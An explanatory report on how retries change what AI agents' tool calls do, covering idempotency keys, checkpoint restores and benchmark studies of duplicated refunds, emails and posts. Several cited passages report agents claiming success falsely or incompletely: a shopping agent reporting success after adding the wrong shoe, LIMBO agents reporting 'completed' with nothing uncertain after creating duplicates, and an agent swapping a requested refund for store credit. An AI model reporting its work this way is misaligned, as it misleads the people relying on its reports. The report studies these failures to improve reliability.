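# How retries change the meaning of AI agents' work

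## What is a retry, and how can it change what the work means?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal, such as answering a customer or changing code, by choosing actions and reading their results. Steps often fail because a connection drops, a service is busy or an output has the wrong format. The software around the model then usually tries again. A retry is any further attempt at a step after an earlier attempt failed, was rejected or got no clear answer. In ordinary software a retry repeats the same operation, but when a language model rewrites the operation, the new version can do something different. The run can then end without an error even though the user did not get what she asked for.

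### The agent and the software around it

The model only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, assembles the model's input, runs the actions the model writes, records the conversation and controls when to retry. An action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program or service that gives the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Some tool calls only read information, such as the details of an order. Others have side effects, which are lasting changes such as a payment or a sent email, and these remain whatever happens to the agent afterwards.

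Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, describe the work as a loop. The state S holds the goal, the conversation so far, stored material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. From S the harness builds an input, and the model produces an output Y. The harness parses Y into an action A, the outside world returns an observation O, and the next round starts from an updated state:

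S → Y → A → O → next S

Their running example is a customer-support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and credit, and pass a case to a human. Suppose an employee tells such an agent, "refund customer A 40 dollars for the March invoice, email her, leave her subscription alone." Only customer A should get the money, as a refund of 40 dollars for the March invoice, and she should get it once. She should also get an email, and her subscription should stay as it is. Together these conditions make up the user's intent. Two are easy to overlook: "once", because people don't write it down, and the unchanged subscription, because no completed step can prove it.

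Operational success covers only what the pipeline can register: the step ended, the output passed its check (any automatic test that decides whether to accept an attempt), and no error remains. An agent can succeed in this sense without doing what it was asked to do, even when nothing is retried. TinyFish's *Practitioner's Corner*, a company newsletter, describes an agent that had to put a particular sneaker into an Amazon cart. It added the wrong shoe and reported success.

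### Why ordinary software can repeat itself

Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address to a given street is idempotent, but adding 40 dollars to her balance is not. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, lists the web's standard requests for reading, replacing and deleting as idempotent and notes that POST, which programs often use to create something, is not guaranteed to be. If a client can't tell whether an idempotent request arrived, it can safely send the request again.

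A refund is hard to retry safely because, after a timeout, the client does not know whether the server acted. As Jena explained in an early proposal for a web standard, the failure could have affected either the request or the response. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it is simple to perform an action at most once (send one request and never repeat it) or at least once (repeat until a confirmation arrives), but harder to perform it exactly once. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with the original request and every retry. If the service has already completed a request with that key, it returns the first response without acting again.

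All of this assumes that the repeated request is the same as the first. MDN and Jena both define idempotence in terms of "identical requests", and a later version of the proposal, the IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), lists reuse of a key with different content as an error. Resending a recorded request meets this assumption, but a model that writes the request again may change it.

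### Why the second request differs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token it computes a score z for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. In a toy example with invented scores, Hydari and Iqbal get probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request, all at T = 1. Two independent draws agree only 47% of the time (the sum of the squares), so a second attempt at the same step would more often than not begin with a different action. At T = 0.5, the probability of looking up the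 order rises to 0.869, but two draws still differ in nearly a quarter of cases. Real agents often put more of the probability on a single tool than this. But even one different token can matter, because everything generated after it depends on it. For example, a database query for customers whose status is "active" looks almost the same as one for "active" or "pending", but the two return different people.

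Hosted models can still vary between runs at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the best-known explanation. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on the load and changes the order of the sums. One user's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied.

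The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company used low-level routines that keep the order of additions fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42. Based on results like these, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repetition as a tractable engineering problem. But exact repetition requires control over the machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 runtime configurations with decoding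 that always takes the top token, because such hardware conditions vary with what is available and users often can't control them.

Making a model perfectly repeatable would be of limited help with retries, because the same input would return the same rejected output. To get a better answer, the harness has to change something, usually by adding the error message to the input. The model then writes from a different state S, so the probabilities of its possible outputs change, in addition to any random variation between attempts.

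This variation matters more in practice when the work is longer. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, ran its main question-answering test six times at temperature zero, and the scores stayed within 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. More answers than that may have changed, since gains and losses cancel in a total. Scores vary more for coding agents, which take many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of software repairs. One model at temperature zero solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks in ten identical evaluations. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solution strategies. This variation is also why people retry. Another agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five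 attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

Runs that differ are not necessarily wrong, however. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks with simulated tools, at temperature 1.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement across runs was 0.87 for the order of tools but only 0.69 for the values passed to them. Differences in the values did not predict failure (the correlation was 0.12, indistinguishable from zero), because many were as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". Differences in the choice of tools did predict failure. The half with more consistent choices got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent half. This is good evidence against treating every rewording as a fault, but weaker evidence about retries, because each run started from scratch. No run followed a failure, and no tool kept the effects of an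 earlier run, so an agent could not, for example, issue a second refund after a first. Also, none of the six was a frontier model by the time the study appeared.

### Four kinds of retry

Pan, in the practitioner's post *Idempotency Is Not Optional in LLM Pipelines*, separates retrying because a response got lost from retrying because the answer was bad. A retry after a lost response should return the original result without any new work, while a retry after a bad answer should do the work again. Pan blames many production bugs on harnesses that put both under a single "maximum retries" setting. Agents add two more cases, because they make plans and because harnesses save and restore their state. The refund request can go wrong in all four cases.

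The first kind of retry is resending the same request. The payment service carries out the refund, but its response never arrives. After thirty seconds, the harness resends the recorded request without calling the model. If the request has no idempotency key, the service pays again, and customer A now has 80 dollars. The log shows one timeout followed by one successful refund. This retry repeats the request exactly but breaks the unwritten condition that the refund happen only once.

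Regeneration after a rejected output works differently, because the model writes a new request. Suppose the harness checks each refund request against a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and values, and the model has written "40 dollars" where the schema requires a whole number. The harness returns the error, the model writes 40, and the request passes. But the payment service counts in cents, so customer A receives 40 cents. The log records a failed validation, a successful second attempt and a completed refund, even though the rejected request was the one with the right amount.

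Replanning follows a step that failed for a reason unrelated to the request itself. The refund tool returns a message that the payment provider is temporarily unavailable. The agent also has a tool for store credit, so it issues 40 dollars of credit for the March invoice and sends the email. The log shows one failed step, one recovery and a completed task. Checks on the person, the sum, the invoice and the count would all pass. But the employee asked for a refund, and customer A got credit she can spend only in the shop. If the agent drafted the email before the failure, it may even have told her that her money is on its way.

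The last kind of retry starts from a checkpoint, a saved state to which the harness can return the agent after a crash. In one example, the agent refunds 40 dollars under a reference it made up, and the harness crashes before it saves the new state. The harness then restores the checkpoint from just before the refund, which resets the conversation and the agent's notes but not the payment service's records. The restored state has no record of the refund, so the model issues it again with a new reference. The payment service treats the two requests as separate orders and pays both (a key that survives the restart is one remedy). Again, a refund meant to happen once happens twice, but this time the log of the restored run shows a single refund and no error, not even a timeout that might suggest a problem.

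The kind of retry depends on the harness as much as on the fault. After the same timeout, one harness resends the recorded request, while another passes the error to the model, which may write a refund request that doesn't quite match the first. Pan describes this problem, in which the agent mistakes the timeout for a failure and calls the tool again, so the tool runs twice.

### What counts as semantic drift

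Semantic drift occurs when one of the request's conditions is lost or changes across attempts, even though the user didn't change it. All four refunds above are examples. Three other situations produce the same wrong result but are not semantic drift.

The first attempt may already have contained the error. If the agent misread the invoice and wrote 400 dollars, a retry that repeats 400 preserves the mistake but didn't cause it. The request may also have been ambiguous. If customer A had two invoices in March, two attempts can pick different ones and both be defensible. Yagubyan found that deliberately vague tasks lowered the agreement of tool values from 0.72 to 0.52 with no failure or retry involved, so some variation between attempts comes from the wording of the task. Or the employee may have written "make it 50" between the two attempts, in which case the intent has changed and an agent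 that sticks to 40 is wrong.

A retry is the source of the loss only if the first attempt, or a fresh one, would have kept the condition. An attempt should be judged by what it asked for, even if it failed. "40 dollars" was rejected for its format, but the amount was right. If the first attempt doesn't settle the question, one can run the task again from the beginning. *LLM debugging starts with retry-versus-rewrite triage*, a personal working note, proposes running the same input several times. An intermittent failure suggests an unlucky draw, while a persistent one suggests that the request allows the wrong reading. The note also cautions that lowering the temperature can make an intermittent failure persistent, because it settles the model on a single reading.

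Because outputs vary, "would have kept" can only be expressed as a rate. If 95 of 100 fresh attempts get the amount right but only 80 of 100 attempts after a rejection do, the retry accounts for 15 of the 20 wrong amounts, and the other 5 would have happened anyway. Both figures have to come from the same tasks. Agents retry mostly where the first attempt failed, and those tasks are harder than average, so comparing all retried runs with all first attempts makes retrying look worse than it is. The "once" condition needs no statistics, because the first refund met it until the second was issued.

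Researchers have not settled on a meaning for the term. Dixit (2026), in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, comes closest to the definition above. In his study, an agent edits images, a second model checks the result against the instruction, and the agent revises its plan up to four times. He defines "semantic drift" as a loss of alignment between the instruction's intent and the agent's evolving internal state, and classifies about 28% of failures as drift. He left out timeouts and tool errors, so his count covers only regeneration after a rejected result. It also does not separate drift from a plan that missed the intent on the first attempt.

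Other accounts of drift don't require a failure. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual divergence over any long run. As the record of past steps grows, the model's attention spreads more thinly over the early part, which contains the request, and the agent begins to work toward consistency with its own earlier outputs. The paper equates this with what other researchers call goal drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) similarly describes progressive deviation from the original intent while the outputs stay formally valid, as when a financial agent shifts from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. Its figures, including those for a proposed stability index, come from simulated workflows, not observed agents.

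The two usages overlap in practice because each failed attempt and error message usually joins the record that the model reads, so a run with many retries is also a long run. When an agent drops a condition on its fifth attempt, the cause may be the rejections or the length of the text. Only a comparison with equally long runs in which nothing failed could show which. On either usage, the double refund after a timeout would not count as drift, since no model took part in the second payment. Customer A still has 80 dollars, which is a reason to define the term by the conditions of the request rather than the state of the model.

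## What happens when an agent repeats a tool call whose outcome is unknown?

After a timeout, the agent knows only that customer A's refund request went unanswered. The request may have been lost, the service may have paid but its response was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and be paid in a minute or an hour. If the request was lost, someone has to send it again or customer A gets nothing. If the service has paid or is still going to, sending the request again pays her twice, even though every call succeeded and the employee implicitly asked for only one refund.

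Some harnesses are designed to repeat a tool call even though the first call may have taken effect. Conductor is a workflow engine that can run an agent's steps. *Failure semantics for AI agents*, part of its documentation, explains that if retries are switched on and a tool does not answer in time, Conductor sends a new request, although the first may still be in progress. In another scenario, a worker process sends an email and crashes before reporting that it did, so a new worker picks up the step and sends the email again. Conductor guarantees that a step runs at least once, and its documentation advises developers to build tools that tolerate repeats.

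### What checking can settle, and what it can't

The obvious precaution is to check whether the first call succeeded before retrying. The agent asks the payment service for customer A's recent refunds and stops if the 40-dollar refund is listed. This works when the refund went through and only the response was lost. But if the request is still being processed, the refund won't be listed yet, and the agent can't distinguish this from a request that failed. Many services also take time to show completed actions. A new entry may take minutes to appear in a search index or a mail program's Sent folder.

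*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no strategy lets an agent avoid this problem. The proof compares two worlds in which an agent sends a non-idempotent request without an idempotency key, and the request times out. In the first world, the service never executes the request. In the second, the service executes it after a delay δ, and the new entry takes a further time λ to appear when the agent reads the service's records. Until then, everything the agent can read is the same in both worlds.

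Suppose an agent always finishes the task in the first world within some time T. It can finish there only by resending the request, so it must do so within that time. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent in the second world has seen exactly the same things up to the point of resending, so it resends the request there too. The original request then arrives, and the effect happens twice.

The proof covers agents that finish the task on their own, with no key and no known limit on the delay. It doesn't apply if the agent hands the matter to a person. It also doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay Δ, because the agent can then wait Δ + λ and read the records before deciding. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

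With an idempotency key, an agent can safely repeat a call without knowing what happened the first time, provided the service meets the conditions in Li's second proposition. The service must execute each key at most once, return the original outcome to repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client can then keep sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The request takes effect at most once because every copy, including any still in a queue, carries the same key, and at least once because the client doesn't stop before the service confirms.

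Real services meet these conditions within limits. *Idempotent requests*, part of the payment service Stripe's documentation, says that keys can expire once they are 24 hours old and that a request reusing an expired key counts as new. Stripe also saves failures, so if the first request ended in a server error after execution had begun, every repeat with that key returns the same error. Repeating the request is then safe but may never get customer A her refund.

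### How often agents act twice

Li built the LIMBO benchmark to measure what agents do in these situations. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, mail, a database and software deployment. The tasks are ordinary office work, such as announcing a software release on two platforms, opening a ticket with the links and emailing a summary. As the agent works, LIMBO injects one of twelve faults into a chosen write (a call that changes something).

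Some of these faults are unambiguous, such as a message that the service is busy and the agent should try later. Others are ambiguous because the agent can't tell them apart. A timeout, for instance, can follow a request that never ran, one that ran at once or one that will run 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In another fault, the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message.

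The grader checks a ledger of everything the services carried out and doesn't use a model as a judge. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the grader still counts a duplicate, because the customer did pay twice. Li ran nine models from five providers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in a bare loop that passes tool calls back and forth. Some runs instead used one of three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI). The study covers 25,930 episodes.

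The main results separate six frontier models from two weaker ones. (Li leaves the ninth, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its episodes.)

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the answer got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service executed it but returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
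| The service executed it 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models do well in the first row because after a timeout they nearly always read the records before acting. Weaker models often skip this check. In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, got a server error, immediately sent the email again and reported the task as complete, although both emails had gone out.

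Checking for an earlier result before retrying doesn't prevent duplicates if the first request is still being processed. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a release on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. It listed the recent LinkedIn posts, found nothing and posted again. It then listed the posts once more, opened the ticket, sent the email and reported completion. The original post appeared ninety seconds after the first attempt, so the release was announced twice.

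All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records lag, and they waited for the documented lag starting from the timeout instead of from when the request took effect. LIMBO's mail folder, for example, lags by two minutes. A message that leaves 90 seconds late shows up there after three and a half minutes, so an agent that looks two minutes after the timeout finds nothing. In the 84 episodes where the agent never resent the request, almost every effect happened exactly once. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for late requests, 25%. In one run, it asked the simulated on-call operator about the missing post instead of posting again.

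Double delivery gives the agent no error to react to, and all eight models in the pooled results had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%. That rate mostly reflects which tools LIMBO includes. Tools that tolerate repeats and requests that already carry a key produce no duplicates, and the rest produce them whatever the model does. The percentages in the table don't estimate how often deployed agents duplicate their work, because Li injected the faults. The agents created no duplicates in episodes without a fault.

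Li also used a statistical model to estimate how much the choice of AI model, the tool's contract and the type of fault each contribute to differences in duplicates. The contract covers whether the service accepts keys, whether repeats are harmless and whether the agent can read back the result. When an immediate check can reveal what happened, the AI model accounts for 53% of the explained variance and the contract for 30%. When a check can't reveal it, because the request is still in flight or arrived twice, the contract accounts for 81% and the AI model for 8%. The type of fault accounts for the rest in both cases.

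The model's 53% share depends on having weak models in the sample. In the harness experiment, which used only frontier models, the model's share for the same faults was 39% and the contract's was 42%. Li added the split between the two classes of fault after registering the analysis plan. In the planned analysis, which pooled all the faults, the model's share was only 9%. But the split follows from the first proposition, which makes it more believable than a pattern found by searching the data.

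The harness made very little difference. Duplicate rates were 27% to 30% in the three production harnesses and 26% in the bare loop. However, Li restricted all of them to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same instructions, which removes some of the ways harnesses normally differ.

In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated 13% of non-idempotent writes when they had no records to check, compared with 28% when the service offered up-to-date records and 31% when the records lagged. They trusted the records when they had them, but asked the operator in 87% of cases when they didn't. The comparison makes asking a person look better than it should, because LIMBO's operator always answers truthfully and takes 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has already gone through.

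All of these rates come from tasks that ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. The employee who asked for customer A's refund included no such sentence. Li also ran matching episodes without it on six of the models. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. On the resolvable faults, the weaker models went from 29% to 51% and the frontier models from 4% to 7%. Duplicates are therefore more likely when the user doesn't ask for each action to happen only once, although stronger models seem to treat this as implied when a check can resolve the fault.

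Tool descriptions also affect the duplicate rate. When Li deleted the notes about lagging records from them, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on matched episodes. An explicit warning that a tool was not idempotent didn't reduce duplicates (24%).

### The price of waiting and the effect of keys

Waiting is the only remedy that requires nothing from the service but a known time limit. Li tested it with software that holds back a repeated request, waits for a set time plus the documented lag, then checks the records and sends the request only if the effect is missing. Late requests always took effect after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table shows how often every effect happened exactly once and, for the variable delays, the mean simulated time per episode.

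| Policy | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, variable delay | Mean time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without help | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Every write accepts a key | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Every write accepts a key, and software attaches it | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

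If the delay has a short and known limit, waiting is better than using keys. With the fixed delay, a two-minute wait was also enough to reach 99%. With variable delays, the agents spent most of an hour on each episode and still did worse than with keys. The exact figures depend on the range of delays that Li chose, but any finite wait leaves some risk if delays have no upper limit.

In LIMBO's original version, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. For the rows with keys, Li added key support to all eleven and a line to each tool's description. Nobody told the agents to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faults in this experiment, from 61% to 9% for late requests, and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. With keys on every write, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any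 of the four harnesses.

The remaining duplicates came from how the agents handled the keys. In 432 cases an agent resent a late request with its original key, and none of these created a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, so adding one to the second attempt couldn't prevent a duplicate, and 68% of these cases ended in one. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it, and both times the effect happened twice. The model had rewritten a string that needed to stay the same, which is a minimal form of semantic drift. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, guidance for builders of agents, warns against this kind of key. The next section covers how software should form keys and how a key can survive a restart.

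Agents can use keys only where tools accept them, and the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't require that. The project's blog (2026) lists the labels a tool can carry. One of them, "idempotentHint", marks a tool as safe to repeat and is off by default. But every label is only a hint, and none indicates that a tool accepts a key. Li argues that every non-idempotent tool should accept a key as a standard argument, provide a way to check each write, and document a limit on delays.

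### Software that checks before it retries

If a service can't be changed, developers can put software between the model and the tools. The crudest kind repeats any failed request up to three times without telling the model, as many client libraries do. In LIMBO, this cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because when an action succeeded but the response was lost, the software repeated the action before the model received any response.

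*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a more careful version. After an ambiguous response, its wrapper waits briefly and then checks whether the intended result is in place. If the result is there, the wrapper reports success; if it is missing, the wrapper resends the request with the same key; and if the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. The check has to cover the result's content, since a half-written invoice record exists but lacks its amount. Someone therefore has to write a check for each kind of task.

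The experiment tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. One was activating a customer account with a single welcome message, and the other was recording an invoice. Each combination of task, fault level and method got 25 runs. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. At the lowest level, it fell to zero on both tasks, from 20% on the customer task and 32% on the invoice task. With so few runs, the differences on the customer task at the two milder fault levels just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

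The baseline prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so a developer should expect smaller gains than these. Li rebuilt the check-before-retry wrapper in LIMBO and compared it with agents that weren't given those instructions. The wrapper changed exactly-once success by at most one percentage point for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, since these models already check. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models tested, improved from 59% to 62%. The two studies are compatible because a wrapper helps agents that don't check on their own, but it can't detect a request in flight any better than they can.

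Mansoor and colleagues also ran a variant that checks but never retries. In a separate test on the customer task, it did at least as well as the full wrapper, with 80% success and duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for the wrapper. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking and that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. Their success score can also miss duplicates. At the highest fault level, all the wrapped runs on the customer task counted as successful, although a fifth of them contained a duplicate.

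A wrapper can make a good model worse. Li's fullest version, called the guard, attaches keys where tools accept them, waits out the documented lag, blocks repeats that it can't verify and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%. But it also told the model that it would verify before any identical retry. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

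Li also simulated an ideal wrapper with information about every request in flight, which no real wrapper could have. It reached 87%, an upper limit for real wrappers, and nearly all of its remaining failures were double deliveries to tools without keys.

### Whether the agent picks the right key

A key protects a retry only if the agent reuses the right one, and the agent's context may contain others, perhaps in a log or an example from another task. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how easily a second key misleads a model. In software tasks, such as opening an issue or posting a review comment, models made a single choice after a timeout: retry without a key, retry with a key, wait, leave the matter unresolved, or stop and call the task done.

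Liu and colleagues define when a retry is justified, regardless of how it turns out. A retry is justified if the chosen key makes it harmless, or if the original request has ended without an effect and can no longer have one in every situation consistent with what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. An empty search result satisfies neither condition. They replay each decision in three situations, where the original request ended without an effect, is still running, or succeeded but the records don't show it yet. A retry with the wrong key happens to work in the first situation but creates a duplicate in the other two. Leaving the matter unresolved avoids duplicates, but in the first situation the work never gets done.

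Every version of the prompt set the same task, stated the same service guarantees and gave the original key, which was valid. Some versions added one line with a second, useless key. Without that line, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions. When the line described the second key as an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. When the line called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40, retried with the useless key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19.

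Luna showed the same pattern with other wordings. It reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions across three more phrases containing "recovery key", compared with 113 of 120 across three neutral phrases. Labelling the extra key as unrelated prevented wrong retries, but Luna still didn't always use the valid key. With the note "not a recommendation", it used the valid key in 22 of 40 decisions and left the other 18 unresolved. A benchmark that counted only duplicates would give this note the same score as the neutral wording.

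GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key in all 40 decisions under every description, so the finding applies only to Luna. The phrase "recovery key" also arguably suggests that the key should be used. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and Luna might do better with it on. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who writes tool descriptions or error messages, because the safety of a retry depended here on a label that changed nothing about the service.

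In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the models no key and told them almost nothing about what the empty search result proved. Terra and GPT-5.4 usually chose to retry, but they did so 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. The researchers don't treat either choice as better, because the prompt left the guarantees vague.

A single decision is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle a whole task. In a supporting RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol left all 128 decisions unresolved, which looks very cautious. In LIMBO, a model with the same name could make up to 40 tool calls per task and created duplicates in 65% of the late-request episodes. The tasks and settings differed, so the gap could have several causes, but an agent that declines to retry at one step can still do so later. All three studies used simulated tasks rather than real accounts.

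### What the agent reports afterwards

LIMBO agents had to end by reporting a status and listing any operations whose outcome they weren't sure about. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

In many of these reports, the agent repeats what it saw. After a double delivery, it saw only an ordinary success message, but after a timeout, it knew that one request had gone unanswered and that it had sent another. If it had reported both facts, the employee would have had a reason to check customer A's account. A report that says only "Completed" gives the employee no such reason. If the first refund was only late, even an employee who checks right away may find a single payment of 40 dollars.

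## How can a system tell a repeated action from a new one?

An agent that can still see its first attempt can copy the idempotency key from it. But if the agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the refund, it has no record of the refund to copy the key from, even though customer A still has the money.

### What happens when a harness restores a checkpoint

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a bank transfer. An agent sends Bob 500 dollars, then crashes when another service returns a malformed response. After being restored, the agent repeats the transfer under a new reference, so the bank's check for duplicates doesn't catch it and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

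All ten trials with a restore ended in a duplicate, and none of the ten without a restore did. The trials used a single model, Qwen3-32B, in the Claude Code harness, with a simulated bank. The failure happens easily in this setup, but with so few trials the true rate could still be about 70%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the duplicates to rounding differences that make hosted models vary even at temperature zero. Ordinary random sampling would be enough to cause them, since a model that can't see the old reference is unlikely to generate the same one again. A restore can also bring back single-use approvals that were already spent, so the service that accepts them needs its own record of which ones have been used.

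The researchers also collected user reports and documentation from 12 agent frameworks and found problems with repeated or leftover side effects in all of them. For example, CrewAI users reported emails being sent twice, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after a retry. A maintainer of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, confirmed that it runs steps again and said its architecture makes this hard to fix. The survey can't show how often these problems occur, and some of the reports concern other faults, such as an undo function in the code editor Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

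Frameworks handle restarts differently. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares the documentation of three. CrewAI is documented as resuming "without re-running completed work". The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation warns that code before a pause will run again and tells developers to make it safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks and returns them on resumption, but only for steps the developer has marked as tasks. For an ordinary return to an earlier checkpoint, *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes LangGraph as keeping the state from before that point and rerunning everything after it, including model and tool calls.

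Khan then tested the frameworks' behavior by running fixed sequences of steps and counting the side effects. Most of these tests involved no language model, so any repetition came from the framework. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had side effects, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph returned stored results after a planned pause but repeated recorded work after the operating system killed the process. The same LangGraph program could therefore refund customer A once if it paused for an approval and twice if it crashed. Each of the five frameworks behaved differently, so a developer who moves a refund agent from one to another can't assume the old precautions still work.

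### Is the problem carelessness or lost memory?

In LIMBO, Li found that agents that could see their key changed it in only 2 of 434 repeats. In ACRFence, every restored agent repeated the transfer under a new reference. The contrast suggests that models can reliably reuse an identifier they can see, and that restoring an agent causes trouble by removing the identifier from view. If so, neither a more capable model nor an instruction to "always reuse your key" would solve the problem after a restart, because the agent wouldn't know that it has a key to reuse.

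However, the two results are not strictly comparable. LIMBO's agents ran on four models, most of them much stronger than Qwen3-32B, and the tool descriptions explained what the key was for. They also knew that a request had timed out, while ACRFence's restored agents had no sign that anything had gone wrong. The measures differed too, since Li counted changed keys among repeated requests and Zheng and colleagues counted duplicate transfers. A direct test would restore the same agent to the same checkpoint with and without its first request in the context. ACRFence's trials without a restore don't provide this comparison, because an agent that never lost its memory had no reason to repeat the transfer.

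### Three ways to form a key

If the agent can't be relied on to remember the key, the software has to supply it. Suppose the refund request names customer A, the March invoice and 40 dollars, with the memo "Refund for March invoice". After a restart, the model writes the same request, but with the memo "March refund, as requested by support".

The simplest method is to compute the key by hashing all the arguments in the request. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The software doesn't need to have saved anything before the crash, because the same request always produces the same key. But the new memo changes the key, so customer A gets a second refund.

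The developer can instead compute the key from chosen fields and leave out the memo, so that rewording the memo doesn't change the key. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system with 85 tools that does this. Each tool's description lists the fields that form the key. If the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the stored result of the first call. But if the employee wants two refunds of 40 dollars for the March invoice, perhaps because two items arrived broken, the second call returns the first refund's result, and the agent reports two refunds although customer A received one.

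Pan and Hou write that the method eliminates a class of data corruption, but they don't report how often it merges requests that should stay separate. In their comparison on 50 tasks, they measured success, wrong identifiers, recovery from errors and human intervention, among other things, but not duplicates or wrongly merged actions. Their tools also accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" where an ordinary interface would require an exact identifier. A key computed from the description could change with the wording, so the software would have to look up the branch first and compute the key from its identifier.

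Choosing the fields more carefully can't fix this completely, because two deliberate refunds can be identical in every field. They are separate because somebody decided on a refund twice. The third method therefore sets the key when the agent decides to act. The harness creates a random key for the new request and stores the key and the request outside the model before sending anything. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs long-lived agents, requires each protected operation to get exactly one lasting identity before its first request goes out and to keep it through all later phases. Li suggests that the harness keep one key per intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry.

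| How the software forms the key | The retry has a reworded memo | The user wants two identical refunds |
|---|---|---|
| From all the arguments | New key, so customer A gets an extra refund | Same key, so the second refund never happens |
| From chosen fields | Same key, so there is no extra refund | Same key, so the second refund never happens |
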